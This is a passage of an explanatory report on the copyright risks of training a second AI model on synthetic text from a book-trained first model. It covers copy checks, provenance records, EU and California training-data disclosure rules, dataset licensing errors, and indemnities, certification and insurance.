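Even at 10%, the corpus costs about a third as much as buying and scanning 500,000 books. A developer can reduce the cost by running cheap checks first, so that an expensive model judge evaluates only the documents that pass. Human review at $1 per 1,000-token document would cost $1,000 per million tokens, thousands of times more than generating them.

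### Keeping the books searchable

A license that requires the developer to delete the books when training ends could make these copy checks impossible, because the books would be gone before the first model generates any text.

Deleting the books but keeping a search index probably wouldn't satisfy such a clause. The index in *Infini-gram mini* can reproduce passages of the original text, so it is effectively another copy of the books.

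Fingerprints, the short codes suggested earlier as a compromise with the publisher, reveal less. Nguyen and colleagues used codes for 13-word sequences to screen the MixtureVitae corpus for benchmark questions, and a developer could store the same kind of code for its books. But a complete list of codes would not fully hide the text. Someone who knew twelve consecutive words of the lighthouse novel could try every word in the dictionary as the thirteenth, see which one produced a code on the list, and continue through the book that way.

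Keeping a random tenth of the codes would make this much harder and still catch most long copies. A copied passage of 50 words contains 38 sequences of 13 words, so the chance that the developer kept none of their codes is 0.9³⁸, or about 2%. MinHash signatures could catch near copies in a similar way.

If a developer keeps only fingerprints of the books, a reviewer who finds a match has no source passage to read and can't tell a copied sentence from a quotation that both texts share. The developer also can't later apply a better filter that needs the full text. A developer that has to delete the books should first finish checking the corpus and test the second model against them.

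## What records and guarantees does the route require?

Even a developer with a clean corpus may have to prove how it built the corpus, because tests on the second model may reveal little. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* proposes requiring some developers to prove a clean lineage. Current law doesn't require this, but a developer claiming fair use bears the burden of proof and will struggle to meet it without records.

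### What to record

Suppose the second model's explanation of photosynthesis resembles a page of the biology textbook, and the publisher complains. The developer should be able to trace its synthetic texts on photosynthesis back to the prompts, the first model and the source works.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Invoice, edition, scan date, image of the copyright page, what happened to the paper copy | The developer acquired the book lawfully and, in Europe, found no printed opt-out |
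| Licenses | The signed contract, linked to every file it covers | The publisher allowed training and synthetic data |
| Generation | Model version, prompt, any source passage in the prompt, settings, date | Which model wrote the text, and from what |
| Removal | Filter version, similarity score, location of the closest source passage, decision | The developer looked for near copies and discarded them |
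| Training | A list of the files in each training run, with a fingerprint of each | Rejected text never reached the second model |

These records are easy to keep if the developer's software writes them during generation, but they may be impossible to reconstruct two years later. At 200 bytes per document, a log for a billion documents takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

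The removal log should normally hold scores and locations instead of the rejected text, so that the developer doesn't build an archive of near copies. But once a US developer expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. In 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. A developer that automatically deletes rejected text therefore needs a way to stop the deletion.

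It should also keep the records for a long time. US copyright owners have three years to sue, but many courts start counting only when the owner discovers, or should have discovered, the infringement. A draft EU procedure would give regulators five years to impose a fine under the AI Act. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

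### The EU's public summary

Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of a model's training content when they place it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this duty also covers open-source models, and that providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

A small second model may fall outside the rule. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or certain other media and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations, and generating its training text with a small first model adds few more. Training it on three trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

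Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

| Training material | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Works licensed from rightsholders | That it has such licenses, and whether they cover text, images or other media |
| Books it scanned itself | A narrative description |
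| Public datasets | The name of any that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Synthetic data from a model on the market | The model's name, with a link to its summary if there is one |
| Synthetic data from any other model, including the provider's own | Information about the model, including a general description of its training data if known and needed |

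In the EU, the second model's developer must generally disclose the first model's sources in broad terms, as far as rightsholders need the information to exercise their rights (last row). The Commission added this requirement partly "to avoid circumvention of the disclosure obligations" elsewhere in the template. A developer that trained the first model itself can't claim not to know its sources. It might write that the model learned from about 100,000 purchased English-language books and an openly licensed corpus. It would not have to list the titles, so the lighthouse novelist still couldn't tell whether her book was among them.

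The template's synthetic-data section also has gaps. It covers text that the provider generated or commissioned, so a company that buys a finished synthetic corpus could apparently report it as a private dataset, with only a general description. It also excludes AI-written image descriptions, such as the captions used to train CommonCanvas.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 2, shows how a large provider completes the form. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators of synthetic data. It also mentions specialized internal and third-party models, but describes only what OpenAI uses them for, not their training data. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5, that model was also trained partly on synthetic data.

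Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The Phi-4 document scored only 9% for transparency about synthetic and other data, even though Microsoft relied heavily on synthetic text. Bria, an image company that reported using only licensed data, had little to disclose and earned an A for usefulness. That grade reflects how well Bria filled in the form, which hardly tests whether its licenses are valid.

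### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million.

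The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outsiders can also prompt an inquiry. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that anyone may report a suspected breach, and that companies building on a model may complain about its provider's copyright policy.

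The European Commission states that the AI Office will check providers' compliance without assessing individual works. An author who wants to find out whether a provider used a particular book would have to pursue that question in a national court or through mediation.

### The copyright chapter of the EU code

The AI Act separately requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. To show that they meet this duty, providers can use the copyright chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts completed on July 10, 2025. The chapter contains five measures, according to Slaughter and May. Signatories must write and follow a copyright policy, copy only lawfully accessible works when crawling the web, and respect opt-outs. They must also reduce the risk of infringing outputs and communicate with affected rightsholders, as Clifford Chance (2025) explains.

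The code's crawling rules matter little to a developer that buys printed books, though it still has to respect valid opt-outs in them. The measure on outputs matters more, and the developer's filter logs would be good evidence that it complied with it. Kennedys warns, however, that following the code does not guarantee compliance with EU copyright law.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. It covers systems released since 2022. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer purchased or licensed them, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer used "synthetic data generation".

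A developer can answer the synthetic-data question with a yes or no, and doesn't have to name the model that wrote the data. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. Rewording a textbook page clearly fits that definition. A developer that prompts a model only with topics could argue that it has no seed data, but answering yes would be safer.

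It is less clear whether California's law requires the second model's developer to disclose the books used to train the first model. The law covers data used to train the public system, the second model, which was trained on synthetic text. But it also refers to datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include the books. If the first model stays in-house, it needs no summary of its own, so a developer that reads the law narrowly could leave the books out of its California disclosure. The EU template would require at least a general description of them.

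Published disclosures contain little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has only one sentence on synthetic data, stating that the company uses it. Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is slightly more informative because it lists "synthetic distilled data" as a source of some of the company's own datasets.

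AB 2013 sets no penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that it would likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is uncertain how a court would count violations for a missing web page.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and destroys trade secrets. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. PPC Land reports that California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against xAI and the judge found the trade-secret claim too abstract. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28, so the law remained in force.

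The trade-secret objection matters for this route because secrecy is a developer's main protection for a corpus that no one owns. But a summary as general as OpenAI's gives a rival almost nothing to copy. The objection would be stronger if California required lists of sources or prompts.

### When licensed data turns out to be wrong

A developer's records are only as reliable as the information its suppliers provide. Ready-made datasets are especially risky, and the developer may need them to teach its first model to follow instructions. *Discit ergo est* (Mahari and Longpre) describes the Data Provenance Initiative, which traced 1,800 datasets back to their creators. In its audit, the initiative reported that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licenses and had error rates above 50%.

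A dataset can be restricted even when its license is missing. Mahari and Longpre report that 23% of the supervised datasets, which pair inputs with the desired answers, had research-only or non-commercial licenses. They also think that using supervised datasets without permission is less likely to be fair use than using scraped text, because their makers created them for AI training and could sell them for that purpose. Another 12% of the curated datasets involved language models, whose providers may restrict training on their outputs.

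A dataset can also have several layers of rights. The question-answering dataset SQuAD contains over 100,000 examples based on 536 Wikipedia articles. A license from the people who wrote the questions doesn't by itself cover the article text, so the developer has to check both layers. Even a developer that gets each dataset's license right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong across 20 datasets.

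Licensed material can also have an unexpected origin. For example, 5% of the pictures used to train Adobe's Firefly, which Adobe had promoted as commercially safe, were AI-generated. Adobe responded that it screens all stock images, including AI-generated ones, for trademarks, recognizable characters and similar problems.

Screening can catch pictures that copy someone's expression, but it doesn't show that every picture came from a lawful source. A contributor who used Midjourney could promise that they hadn't copied anyone, but couldn't know what Midjourney had trained on. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney for infringement in 2025. The EU template might not reveal the problem either, because a provider in Adobe's position could report the pictures as licensed images.

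A book buyer can largely avoid AI-written text by choosing editions published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These editions can still contain plagiarism. If the lighthouse novel contains 20 pages copied from another writer, the developer unknowingly copied that writer's work when it scanned the book.

### Who pays if something goes wrong?

| Arrangement | What it covers | Main limits | Disclosed cost |
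|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier warranty and indemnity | Claims that the supplier lacked the rights it sold | Liability caps and the supplier's ability to pay | Usually part of the license price |
| Customer indemnity | Copyright claims against a provider's business customers | Modified outputs, disabled filters, deliberate copying | Usually part of the subscription |
| Fairly Trained certification | A check that the developer had permission for its training data | Pays no damages and rejects reliance on fair use | $500 to $6,000 a year at launch, plus a submission fee |
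| Insurance | Legal costs and damages, up to a limit | Deliberate acts, known disputes and sometimes AI claims | Premiums are rarely public |

**Supplier warranties.** A warranty lets the developer recover money from the supplier if an author sues, but it doesn't prevent the suit. The developer remains liable even if a supplier did the copying, as in *ROSS*. Suppose the developer pays $1 million for a three-year license to 200 textbooks, and the contract caps the publisher's liability at one year's fees, about $333,000. If the publisher lacked the rights to 20 of the books, ordinary statutory damages could reach $30,000 each, or $600,000, and the publisher would cover little more than half of that.

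A US dealer in used books normally guarantees, even if the contract doesn't mention it, that the book itself doesn't infringe anyone's rights. That guarantee doesn't cover scanning or training. Creative Commons licenses generally disclaim all warranties, so the developer bears the risk of a mistake in an open dataset.

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering indemnities to paying business customers in 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI's terms excluded claims where the customer should have known that the output infringed, ignored safety features, modified the output, or combined it with other companies' products. A developer that trains a second model on the output would probably lose this protection, especially if the training also broke the ban on building competing models.

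Getty Images advertised uncapped indemnification for its image generator, while its cheaper iStock service offered up to $10,000 of legal coverage per picture. Business customers of the biology tutor may ask its developer for a similar promise. If the developer trained the tutor on books it bought, that promise would commit it to paying if its fair use defense failed, and a startup may not have the money.

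**Certification.** Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive, founded the nonprofit Fairly Trained in January 2024. Its certificate requires all training data to be licensed, openly licensed, in the public domain or owned by the developer. The developer must also investigate its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used in each training run. Bria was among the first companies to qualify.

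A first model trained on purchased but unlicensed books would not qualify for certification, because the developer relies on fair use. A certificate for the second model alone would offer little assurance unless the certifier also examined the first model's sources. Certification therefore suits a developer that licenses all its training data, and may help it sell to cautious customers.

**Insurance.** An ordinary US business liability policy covers copyright infringement only in the company's advertising, so a developer needs a specialist policy for technology or media companies. Such a policy may be hard to find. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. California law also bars insurers from paying for losses a company causes willfully, which could rule out claims over deliberate piracy.

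The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. Insurers are wary partly because one appeals court ruling against AI training could produce claims from many developers at once.

Insurance cover could be expensive. As a rough calculation, an insurer that saw a 5% chance of having to pay $1.5 billion would need to charge at least $75 million before its own costs and profit. The extra cost of licensing 500,000 books at $100 each is much lower, at $42.5 million, so at those prices the developer would do better to buy the licenses.
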